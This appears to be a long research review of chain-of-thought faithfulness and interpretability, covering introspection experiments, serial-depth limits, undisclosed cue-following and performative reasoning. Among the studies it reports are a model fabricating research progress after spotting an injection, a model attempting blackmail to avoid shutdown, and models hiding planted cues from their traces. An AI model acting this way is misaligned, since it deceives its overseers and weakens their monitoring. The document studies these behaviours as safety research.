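Models seem able to put some parts of arithmetic into words but not others. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. These readings include the intermediate results but not how the model got 21 from 4 + 17. Perhaps models can report the results of internal steps more readily than the procedures behind them. That would fit Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59, but the evidence comes from different models and tools.

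A model can also leave representations inside the J-space unmentioned. In one experiment, researchers found out which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. They then began its reply with the option it did not prefer. Immediately after this, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option they had written.

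In another case, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The top words in the J-lens reading included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Its reply mentioned neither the results nor the suspicion, and reported invented research progress instead. A model can evidently leave a representation out of its text even when it is able to report it.

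### Reports of injected concepts

Researchers can study self-report more directly by putting known content into a model's activations and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on ordinary text, and added the difference to its activations during a new conversation. Lindsey told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and related the thought to loudness or shouting.

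Lindsey defines introspection as a report that is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and could not be inferred from the model's own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal recognition of the state, not just from a tendency to say the injected word. Opus 4.1 reported the injection immediately, before its text contained any clue. The question about noticing a thought was meant to address the requirement of internal recognition, since a tendency to say "loud" would not by itself produce a yes. Lindsey concedes that this evidence is indirect.

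Even with the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injected thought only about 20% of the time. The correct reports could also contain invented details. For example, the model described the injected thought as overly intense, which the experiment could not verify.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that how often a model reports an injected concept depends heavily on the prompt. They injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which by default reported an injection only 0.3% of the time. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Even in the default condition, the model had information about injections that it denied. Word predictions that the researchers read with the logit lens showed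 clear signs of detection, which grew weaker in the final layers.

Naming the concept was harder. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, and 1.05 bits with prompting. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the nine concepts were equally likely.

Success also varies with the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, at the layer and strength that gave the best results. The model detected 242 concepts in at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often. This cutoff splits the concepts almost in half, which doesn't show that they form two natural groups. It would be useful to know whether other models have trouble with the same concepts.

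Gurnee and colleagues connected these reports to the J-space. In their version, they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept, which it did in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of attention components that most strongly carried J-space content between positions. Disabling random components in the same layers did not lower the rate.

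These experiments mostly test whether a model can identify which concept is present, whereas a faithful trace has to get the causes of an answer right. One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing that. The researchers put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as its own. Its account depended on its internal state, as introspection requires, but the second account was wrong about the word's cause, because the researchers had written "bread" both times.

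### What the boundary predicts about omissions

If the boundary determines what a model leaves out, the model should almost never truthfully mention a cause that never enters the J-space, however many traces it writes. It might mention a cause inside the J-space in some traces but not in others. Zaman and Srivastava made a similar claim about metadata cues. But they also used the logit lens on traces that never mentioned the professor, and found words from that cue. Gurnee and colleagues consider the logit lens a less reliable way to see much of the same structure. At least some unmentioned cues therefore seem to be in a form that the model could report.

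A proper test would take runs in which a cue changed the answer and compare the J-space in traces that mention the cue with that in traces that don't. The main experiments of Gurnee and colleagues don't include this comparison. The closest is a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and called the situation a test in 3%.

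Here an influence that the J-space carried usually appeared in the trace. The 71% isn't a disclosure rate in the sense used for cues, because nobody knows in which runs the suspicion changed the decision. Part of the drop to 3% may be trivial, since the researchers had removed the directions for words the model would use to voice the suspicion.

Even a complete test of this kind would miss the relations between concepts, because a J-lens reading only lists the concepts, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Finding "professor" and "B" in the J-space would not reveal whether the model represents that it chose B because of the professor. In some traces from Young's experiments, the model mentioned the professor but presented the answer as its own conclusion. A boundary between reportable and unreportable concepts cannot explain these traces, because the model reported the concept and left out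 only its role in the answer.

The hypothesis is also hard to use for prediction. Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, and bypasses it when the computation is automatic. They chose tasks where this distinction was clear, and say they can't predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. For now, researchers would have to test a model to find out whether it will disclose a new kind of influence.

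## Whether needing to reason in words predicts disclosure

What a model can put into words is hard to forecast, but what it has to put into words may be easier. If a model cannot work out which answer a cue points to without writing, some of that work has to appear in the trace. The argument has four steps:

1. For each token, a network can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. A longer sequence, in which each step depends on the last, therefore has to pass through tokens that the model writes.
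3. People can read these tokens.
4. An influence that takes a long computation will therefore show in the trace.

If this is right, omissions should occur mostly where a model has little need to reason in words. Researchers measure this need, called necessity, by subtracting the model's accuracy when it must answer immediately from its accuracy with a chain of thought. Necessity would be a convenient predictor because they can measure it without reading any traces.

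### How much fits into one token

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the limit. They split a network into operations on at most two numbers and count the steps in the longest chain of operations that must wait for one another. A chain ends when it reaches something people can read, such as a written token. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because the network can add four pairs, then two pairs, then one. By this count, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest has a depth of at most 11,662. The true depths could be lower, since there may be shorter ways to compute the same thing.

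Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the activations contain at each position, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but doubling the length of the text would add only 60. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 in any open-weight model with a chain of thought, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

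So there is a limit to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, but we can't tell from the limit alone which tasks fit within it. Several thousand operations leave room for a fair amount of reasoning, and Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning.

The limit also depends on the network's design. Some experimental models feed activations back into themselves instead of words, and each pass lengthens the unreadable chain. A thousand passes through the network in the example would give a depth of 4.9 million. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what the developer discloses. Sheffield and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth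 is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that explains the drop in monitorability.

### What has to be written, and what doesn't

The second step of the argument follows from the design of an ordinary Transformer, where results from late layers can reach early layers only through the text. A row of dots cannot carry a result back, because it is the same whatever the model has worked out. It can only give the model more room to compute in parallel. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that solved complex tasks while writing only dots, and concludes that extra tokens provide depth whatever they mean, but the dots add no depth by the measure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

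Still, a model that writes a long trace about something else may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down than one that has to answer at once. The standard measure of necessity could therefore overstate how much a model needs to write out its reasoning.

Training on human writing makes it likely that people can read the tokens, but whether they can is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and how strongly training rewarded anything other than resembling human writing or looking good to people. The measure from Sheffield and colleagues normally counts tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand, even if later training makes the text illegible. Developers can therefore calculate depth before they train a model, but a trace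 can be unreadable even when depth is low.

The last step of the argument seems to me the weakest. If a model has to write out a calculation to decode a cue, the calculation will appear in the trace, but the model doesn't have to add that the result decided its answer. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect the working to appear than to expect the model to give the real reason for its answer.

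### METR's cues that take working out

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested both predictions with 131 cues of varying difficulty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B hard mathematics problems together with a cue to the correct answer. Some cues stated the answer, while others required the model to calculate it. For example, a programmer's note gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

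The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, and METR used only problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a cue. If the model answered correctly when given the cue, the cue was almost certainly the reason. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is much weaker evidence that the model used a cue. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without a cue, the model got 52 wrong on the first run and answered 16 of those correctly on the second.

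METR measured necessity by asking each model to decode a cue without a chain of thought. If the model succeeded at most 1% of the time, the cue required one. All three models could decode the professor, metadata and grader cues from earlier experiments this way at least 99% of the time, so those cues did not require a chain of thought. METR dropped any cue that a model decoded in fewer than 95% of trials with a chain of thought, so a low success rate without one indicates high necessity.

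OpenAI's o3 model then judged the traces by two standards. Under the strict standard, the trace had to acknowledge the cue. Under the relaxed one, it only had to show every major step in decoding the cue. Suppose the cue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the tested model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace fails the strict standard because the source it gives for the numbers is made up, but passes the relaxed one because it shows all the arithmetic.

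METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed a chain of thought to use the cue, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Even those were doubtful, since the model may have solved the original problem. Under the strict standard, however, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex cues. Needing to reason in words therefore ensured that the working was visible, but it did not eliminate omissions.

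The figure of three in 21,272 is probably a little too low. METR's staff reviewed only the traces that the judge had flagged as unfaithful, so they would not have found any that it wrongly passed. METR also wrote an unusual prompt that pressed the models to use the cues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the cues more often. But even if the judge missed nine out of ten failures, the true number would be only about 30.

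METR also tested whether o3 could tell from a trace that the model had used a cue, without seeing the cue itself. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a cue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Surprisingly, it still caught about 99% when the cue was trivial, so detection hardly depended on whether the model needed to reason in words to use the cue. This may be because the problems were too hard for the models. A trace that reaches the right answer without solving the problem looks odd, whether or not it mentions a cue. METR also drew the runs with and without cues from different sets of problems and prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. A detector would have less evidence on a question where the model can write a decent argument for several options.

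### Simple and computed cues in 11 models

In July 2025, Emmons and colleagues reported that Gemini models often followed a simple planted answer without acknowledging it. When the models had to compute the answer from a cue, they followed the cue little more often than chance, and when they did, they usually showed the computation in their written reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and four Gemini models.

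For each model, they randomly chose 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The original experiment had no such filter. Without the filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer suggested by a computed cue about twice as often, presumably because it was more easily swayed, or guessed, on questions it couldn't answer. The filter barely changed how often the model followed simple cues.

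The simple cue put a wrong answer in metadata around the question. The computed cues gave a rule for finding one. In one of them, the model had to calculate (381 × 350) mod 4, the remainder when the product is divided by 4. The product is 133,350, and the nearest multiple of 4 below it is 133,348, so the remainder is 2. The cue numbers the options from A = 0, so 2 means C. The study used five types of computed cue, each at three levels of difficulty. All of these examples point to C:

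| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Number the letters from A = 0 and calculate (X + D) mod 4 |
| Multiplication | Calculate (381 × 350) mod 4 |
| Repeated rule | Start with x = 3, replace x with (83x + 15) mod 97 three times, then take x mod 4 |
| Elimination | The option is not A, and its position is odd |
| Lookup | Calculate (D + V) mod 4, then find the letter at that position in CBDA, counting from 0 |

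For their main comparison, Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model chose the cued answer without disclosing the cue, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer with no cue. With simple cues, the difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 120B) to 38 points (GPT-5.5).

With computed cues, hidden following was close to the baseline for most models. In an earlier forum post, Dhoot gave the largest excess as 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. The paper also reports 5 points for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.5, but 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B. The 17-point result comes from the lookup cue and the other two from arithmetic cues, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, the result shows that hidden following doesn't disappear with every cue that involves a calculation.

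The drop is most convincing in models that started high, such as GPT-5.5, which fell from 38 points to 5. GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron 3 120B and OLMo 3 32B showed little or no difference between the two kinds of cue, but at least the first two had little room for a drop because they started at 3 points. With 60 questions per model, 5 points is only three questions, so the study can distinguish a large hidden effect from a small one but not a small one from none.

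The two kinds of cue were also judged by different tests for disclosure. For simple cues, a judge (usually Gemini 3 Flash) looked for a reference to the planted answer or reliance on it. For computed cues, it checked whether the trace performed the calculation. The difference is much like that between METR's two standards. A trace that decoded the cue and then presented C as a conclusion from biology would pass the test for computed cues. Some of the apparent gain in openness could therefore come from the easier test, but not all of it, because most models also followed the computed cues less often.

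### Unable or unwilling

A model might ignore a computed cue because it can't decode the cue, or because it is less inclined to follow cues that it has to reason about explicitly. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

They also asked the models only to decode the cues, and with a chain of thought almost every model succeeded almost every time. A model that ignored a computed cue could therefore usually have worked it out in its chain of thought. It remains unclear whether the model would have followed the cue if it could have worked it out without writing the steps, or whether it ignored the cue because it could already answer the question.

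Suppose a model follows a simple cue in 40% of runs and a cue it has to compute in 5%. If it would always disclose using the computed cue, it would never follow that cue without disclosing it, even with a stronger incentive. If the 5% rate is low only because the model had little incentive to use the cue, a stronger incentive could raise both disclosed and undisclosed following, and the low rate in this experiment would be little help in forecasting the new rates.

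METR used only cues that the models reliably followed (at least 95% of the time for the Claude models and 60% to 70% for Qwen), so unwillingness to follow them cannot explain why the traces nearly always showed the working. But METR obtained that compliance with a special prompt, while the models in the replication were free to ignore the cue. Each study addresses the other's main weakness, but no single experiment has yet combined cues that models choose to follow with a good measure of whether they could have done so silently.

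### Following and omitting are different tendencies

Dhoot and colleagues also compared how often each model followed the simple cue (approximately its influence rate) with how often it failed to acknowledge the cue after following it (approximately its omission rate). They found no significant correlation between the two rates across the 11 models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the cue most often but had a middling omission rate, while GPT-5.5 had the highest omission rate but followed the cue only moderately often.

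With so few models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a moderate one. The ranking still shows that the influence rate is a poor proxy for the omission rate. The two rates can also move in opposite directions within one model. Between two successive stages of OLMo 3's training, the influence rate fell from 19% to 15%, while the chance-corrected omission rate rose from 43% to 57%.

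Among the five text cues in Young's experiment, those that changed more answers also tended to have higher acknowledgement rates. The rank correlation was 0.9 with Sonnet as the judge and 0.6 with the pipeline. Five cues are too few to establish a rule, and chance switches push both correlations up because they make up a larger share of the switches for weak cues. This pattern is compatible with the different result across models. Models may acknowledge strong cues more often, even though the models that are easiest to sway have neither the highest nor the lowest acknowledgement rates.

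### Necessity as a limit

The need to reason in words depends on the model as much as on the task. For the multiplication cues, it was at most 12 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and between 44 and 56 points for GPT-5.5, but high for most of the other models. Most models could solve the elimination puzzles without writing, but GPT-OSS-120B could not. Without writing, OLMo 3 32B solved 83% of the easiest puzzles, 28% of the middle ones and 4% of the hardest.

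One reason may be that models have learned different methods. The remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4 can be found from the remainders of the two numbers: 381 leaves 1, 350 leaves 2, and 1 × 2 is 2. A model that has learned this shortcut has less to calculate than one that multiplies the full numbers, and larger numbers add little work. Dhoot and colleagues did not examine which method the models used, but for most models, immediate accuracy within each type of cue was about the same at all three levels. Exceptions included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B, whose accuracy on multiplication fell as the numbers grew. How hard a task looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model needs to write.

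The results also depend on how runs that produced no answer are scored. The main results exclude them. When the researchers counted them as wrong, necessity for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the hardest repeated-rule cues was −25 points, because the model often used up its token budget on reasoning before it could answer.

Dhoot and colleagues found no correlation between necessity and disclosure, contrary to the forecast that models would hide computed cues more often when they had less need to write. The rate at which models followed a cue without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and cue type, including those where necessity was low. If the 30% is a share of all runs and not just of those that followed the cue, the rate may be low partly because the models seldom followed these cues.

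That result complicates the explanation for the main finding. If models work out computed cues openly even when they could do so silently, necessity can't be the only reason they disclose them. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that post-training has made writing out such steps a habit. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish a need to think out loud from a propensity to do so. A propensity is less dependable, because further training could change it without making the model better at unwritten reasoning.

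The results make more sense if necessity sets a limit on hidden influence. A model that can only guess at a computed cue without writing will pick the cued option about one time in four, so it cannot follow such cues consistently and silently. Claude Opus 4.8, however, has a necessity of at most 12 points on the multiplication cues and nearly perfect accuracy when it writes, so it can decode about 88% or more of them without writing. The limit would therefore allow it to hide its use of the cue in most runs, but it followed the cue without mentioning it in no more than 30%. We could have used the limit to predict how much GPT-5.5 or Opus could hide, but it would have been very little help in predicting how much they did hide.

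*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly limits its claim to tasks that require explicit intermediate steps, where it says the visible trace is part of the reasoning and is most useful to a monitor. Many of the influences people worry about don't require such steps. METR gives the example of a model that considers protected characteristics when reviewing a résumé, which it may do without written reasoning. The hidden preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan and hiring decisions are also of this kind. When a model has little need to reason in words, it can leave such a preference out of its trace, but we can't tell from this whether it will.

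## Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Models often write long traces even when they have little need to reason in words. The reasoning is performative if the model is already confident of its answer and the trace doesn't disclose this. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. From the first step, a probe on its activations showed more than 90% confidence in option B. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's reading did not change.

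### Three readings of an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues cut off traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at successive points. They then tried to predict the model's eventual answer from each partial trace in three ways:

- An attention probe read the activations. This kind of probe learns which positions in the text matter, pools their activations, and gives a probability for each option.
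- The model itself had to answer at once, as in the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues.
- A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the question and the text so far. It named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if it couldn't tell yet.

The pooling was essential. On MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its errors marked, an ordinary probe that read one position at a time was right 32% of the time, while the attention probe was right 88% of the time.

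On these questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the judge caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three readings began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast by comparing how fast the readings improve:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of judge accuracy|

They smoothed the accuracy curves and took the slopes at every 5% of the trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over a trace, a slope of 0.2, and the judge's rises from 20% to 100%, a slope of 0.8. The score is the difference between the slopes, 0.6, which is also how much the gap between the two accuracies closes. If both rise from 30% to 95%, the score is 0.

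| Model and questions | Probe against judge | Forced answer against judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score measures how the gap changes, not how large it is. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the judge throughout, the score would be zero even though the text lagged. The absolute values also depend on the judge's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. A judge with looser instructions would probably have named the answer sooner and narrowed the gap. But the judge had the same instructions for both sets of questions, so they are less likely to explain the difference between the sets.

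Another possible problem is that the probes were trained on MMLU-Redux and applied unchanged to GPQA Diamond, where their average accuracy was 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 51% for GPT-OSS. A weak probe could miss an answer the model already had, making the reasoning look more genuine than it was. However, forced answers, which don't depend on a probe, show the same drop between the two sets.

### Model size and second thoughts

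Boppana and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU-Redux with four distilled models, smaller Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave results similar to one another. In the full 671-billion-parameter model, the probe could read the answer almost from the start. The gap between probe and judge was also smaller in the smaller models, especially early in the trace.

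They suggest this is because the same question is harder for a smaller model, which has to work more of it out in writing. That is plausible, but the probes may also contribute to the trend. The probes failed at many layers in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, possibly because their training was unstable.

They also looked at second thoughts, where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. If a model wrote "wait" while its internal confidence stayed high, the doubt would be for show. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Second thoughts occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps in these traces, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the corresponding rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

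A ratio of about two to one is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that such points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in internal confidence. If traces in both groups had the same number of steps, about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's second thoughts would come from the consistently confident traces. The comparison group also contains every trace whose confidence was ever below 90%, including some whose confidence may never have shifted much.

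Individual second thoughts are even harder to match to specific changes in confidence. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in confidence as in other stretches, but this did not hold on GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window and the minimum size of shift counted. A trace with many second thoughts is more likely to come from an uncertain model, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that the model's confidence has just changed.

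### Whether easier questions produce more performative reasoning

Boppana and colleagues conclude that easier tasks produce more performative reasoning, but two sets of questions are weak evidence for a forecasting rule. MMLU-Redux is easier than GPQA Diamond, but it also mostly requires recall, whereas GPQA Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. Either difference could explain the result. GPT-OSS's score also fell by about half on the harder questions, while DeepSeek-R1's fell almost to zero, so difficulty can't be the only factor.

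*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) comes closer to separating difficulty from recall. Jia and Mu planted errors in reasoning traces, much as Lanham and colleagues did, on questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. Across 29 MMLU subjects with the same format, the model ended with a wrong answer in 7.5% of continuations for high-school psychology and 53.7% for global facts. Global facts is about as pure a test of recall as MMLU offers, so recall alone doesn't make the written steps irrelevant to the answer. The link between difficulty and wrong answers also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and, more weakly, in a distilled DeepSeek model.

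Part of this pattern may come from guessing. A model with little knowledge of a subject still gets some questions right by luck, and almost any disturbance could change a lucky answer. The test measures whether the text can change the answer, not when the model became confident in it.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's answer before it wrote anything with its answer after the trace, and tracked how the probability of the final answer changed with each step. The tasks were commonsense questions, reasoning puzzles, law-school admission tests and GPQA. Ordinary chat models changed their answer in 25% of cases and reasoning models in 24%. Consistent with the rule, the chat models' confidence hardly moved during the trace on most tasks but did move on GPQA. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, showed much the same contrast.

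The distilled models fit this pattern less well. On the same questions, they changed their answer in 65% of cases, and their confidence often jumped only at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that these models depend heavily on their traces, but the 65% is probably inflated. Without a trace, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model got 19% on five-option commonsense questions, which is about chance, while a chat model from the Qwen2.5 series it was built on got 87%. The distilled model probably retains much of this knowledge but can't produce the right answers when it has to skip its usual reasoning. Boppana and colleagues also found that, in the two smallest distilled models, probes predicted the eventual answer much better than forced answers did.

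Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added professor and metadata cues to the questions. In two of the smaller distilled models, traces that did not acknowledge the cue often raised the model's confidence in the cued answer. In the reasoning models, confidence in the cued answer started high and stayed high, even when the trace acknowledged the cue. These results support nostalgebraist's point that a trace can be faithful without influencing the answer, or the reverse, so we could not use forecasts of performative reasoning to predict how often a model omits cues.

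In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They call the sentence that raised a model's confidence most the commitment boundary, and argue that its position depends more on the model's family than on the difficulty of the task. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, while GPT-OSS-20B reached it after 43% to 68%. These ranges don't overlap, so knowing which of the two models wrote a trace would have predicted the boundary better than knowing which problem set it came from.

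However, Scalena and colleagues excluded traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and these easy cases are where the rule predicts the most performative reasoning. Their result limits the rule among questions where a model needs its trace, but it does not test whether performative reasoning is more common on easier questions.

The widest comparison gives mixed evidence. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens to check whether the activations already favored the correct answer, and searched the text to check whether the trace had stated it. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Average agreement across models was highest on GPQA Diamond (78%) and lowest on ProsQA, a planning benchmark (27%).

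So GPQA again looks less performative than other tasks. But agreement tended to be lower where a chain of thought improved accuracy more, which is the opposite of what the rule would suggest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four models had about 90% agreement and the other five had between 13% and 25%. The high group included the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, but the 14-billion-parameter one was in the low group. Neither difficulty, model size nor model family explains this split, which may partly reflect how well the logit lens works on each model.

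The contrast between easy recall questions and GPQA has appeared with several models and methods, so it is reasonable to expect the same contrast in a new model. The evidence for a general ordering of tasks by difficulty is much weaker.

### Whether a readable answer is a decision

These studies mostly treat an answer as settled if researchers can read it from the activations or force the model to state it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) objects that a probe may instead be detecting the option the model is about to mention. When a model weighs several options in its reasoning trace, it has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it.

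To separate the two, they used artificial reasoning puzzles in which all the candidates had the same role, so that surface cues did not reveal the answer. In each trace, they found the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and kept only the cases where it had not yet named the right one. At that point they trained one probe to predict the candidate the model would mention next and another to predict its final answer.

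| Model | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

A probe could read the final answer from Qwen3.5-4B only as the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 86% of the time one token before. At one token, the probe was mainly detecting the next word, so the 86% is weak evidence that it had found a decision.

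Another experiment in the same paper limits the objection. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU and used the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, while the probe for the option the trace would mention next beat its baseline by only 23. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, the probe for the final answer was 40 points above its baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was reading the model's answer rather than solving the questions itself.

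Words the model was about to write are therefore unlikely to explain most of the early readings on MMLU. Han and colleagues couldn't establish why the two experiments gave different results, because the task, the model and the type of probe all changed together. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of the probes failed to train.

Their more general point still holds, since an accurate forecast is possible before the outcome is fixed. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. After DeepSeek-R1 had considered each option, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 was 90%. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the versions in its trace, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another option. If the trace had ended at step 37, the model would have seemed to have already decided.

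A forced answer shows what a model would answer if stopped at that point, but not whether the answer would have changed had the model continued. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in calculations with carries, the answer a model gave when stopped usually became stably correct only near the end of the trace. The paper recommends checking whether an early answer persists at later points and whether changing the decoded information changes the output. The "New World Order" example passes the first check, but Boppana and colleagues did not do the second.

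### Text that checks an answer

As with the early-answering test, text that leaves the answer unchanged may still be a real check. If a model checks its first answer in each of 100 cases and 90 of those answers are right, the checking appears to have no effect in those 90 traces, even if the same procedure corrects the other ten.

Scalena and colleagues found that the model's confidence in its final answer never fell back below 50% after the commitment boundary. They take this as evidence that later steps have little or no influence on the answer, even though these steps often contain hedging and rechecking. But the way they locate the boundary makes this result likely. If the model had changed an early answer after rechecking it, that answer would have counted as an intermediate guess, and the boundary would normally have come later.

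A second test, on competition mathematics problems, is more informative. The researchers changed half of the numbers in the part of GPT-OSS-20B's trace after the boundary, and the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs. When they removed that part and changed half of the numbers in the remaining text, the answer stayed the same in only 27%. The earlier text mattered more, but the later checks also affected the answer, since corrupting them changed it in over a quarter of runs. Scalena and colleagues caution that text after the boundary may have uses their test can't detect.

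Whether a check is performative also depends on what the model has disclosed in the trace. If it writes that the answer is probably B and that it will verify this, the reader knows which answer it favours. A judge reading the trace could name B at that point, so the check would add little to the score that Boppana and colleagues use. Scalena and colleagues count all text after the boundary, including openly labelled checks. A large amount of such text shows that much of the trace was redundant for the final answer, but not that it misled anyone.

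### Training against performative steps

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried to remove this text through training. They found the first point in each trace where the model, if made to answer, was correct. They labelled every later step performative and trained a probe to recognise such steps. Then they trained distilled models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, giving no reward for a correct response if the probe rated its trace too performative. The probe read the activations of an unchanged copy of the original model, so the model in training could lower its score only by writing different text.

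| Task | Flagged without filter | Flagged with filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
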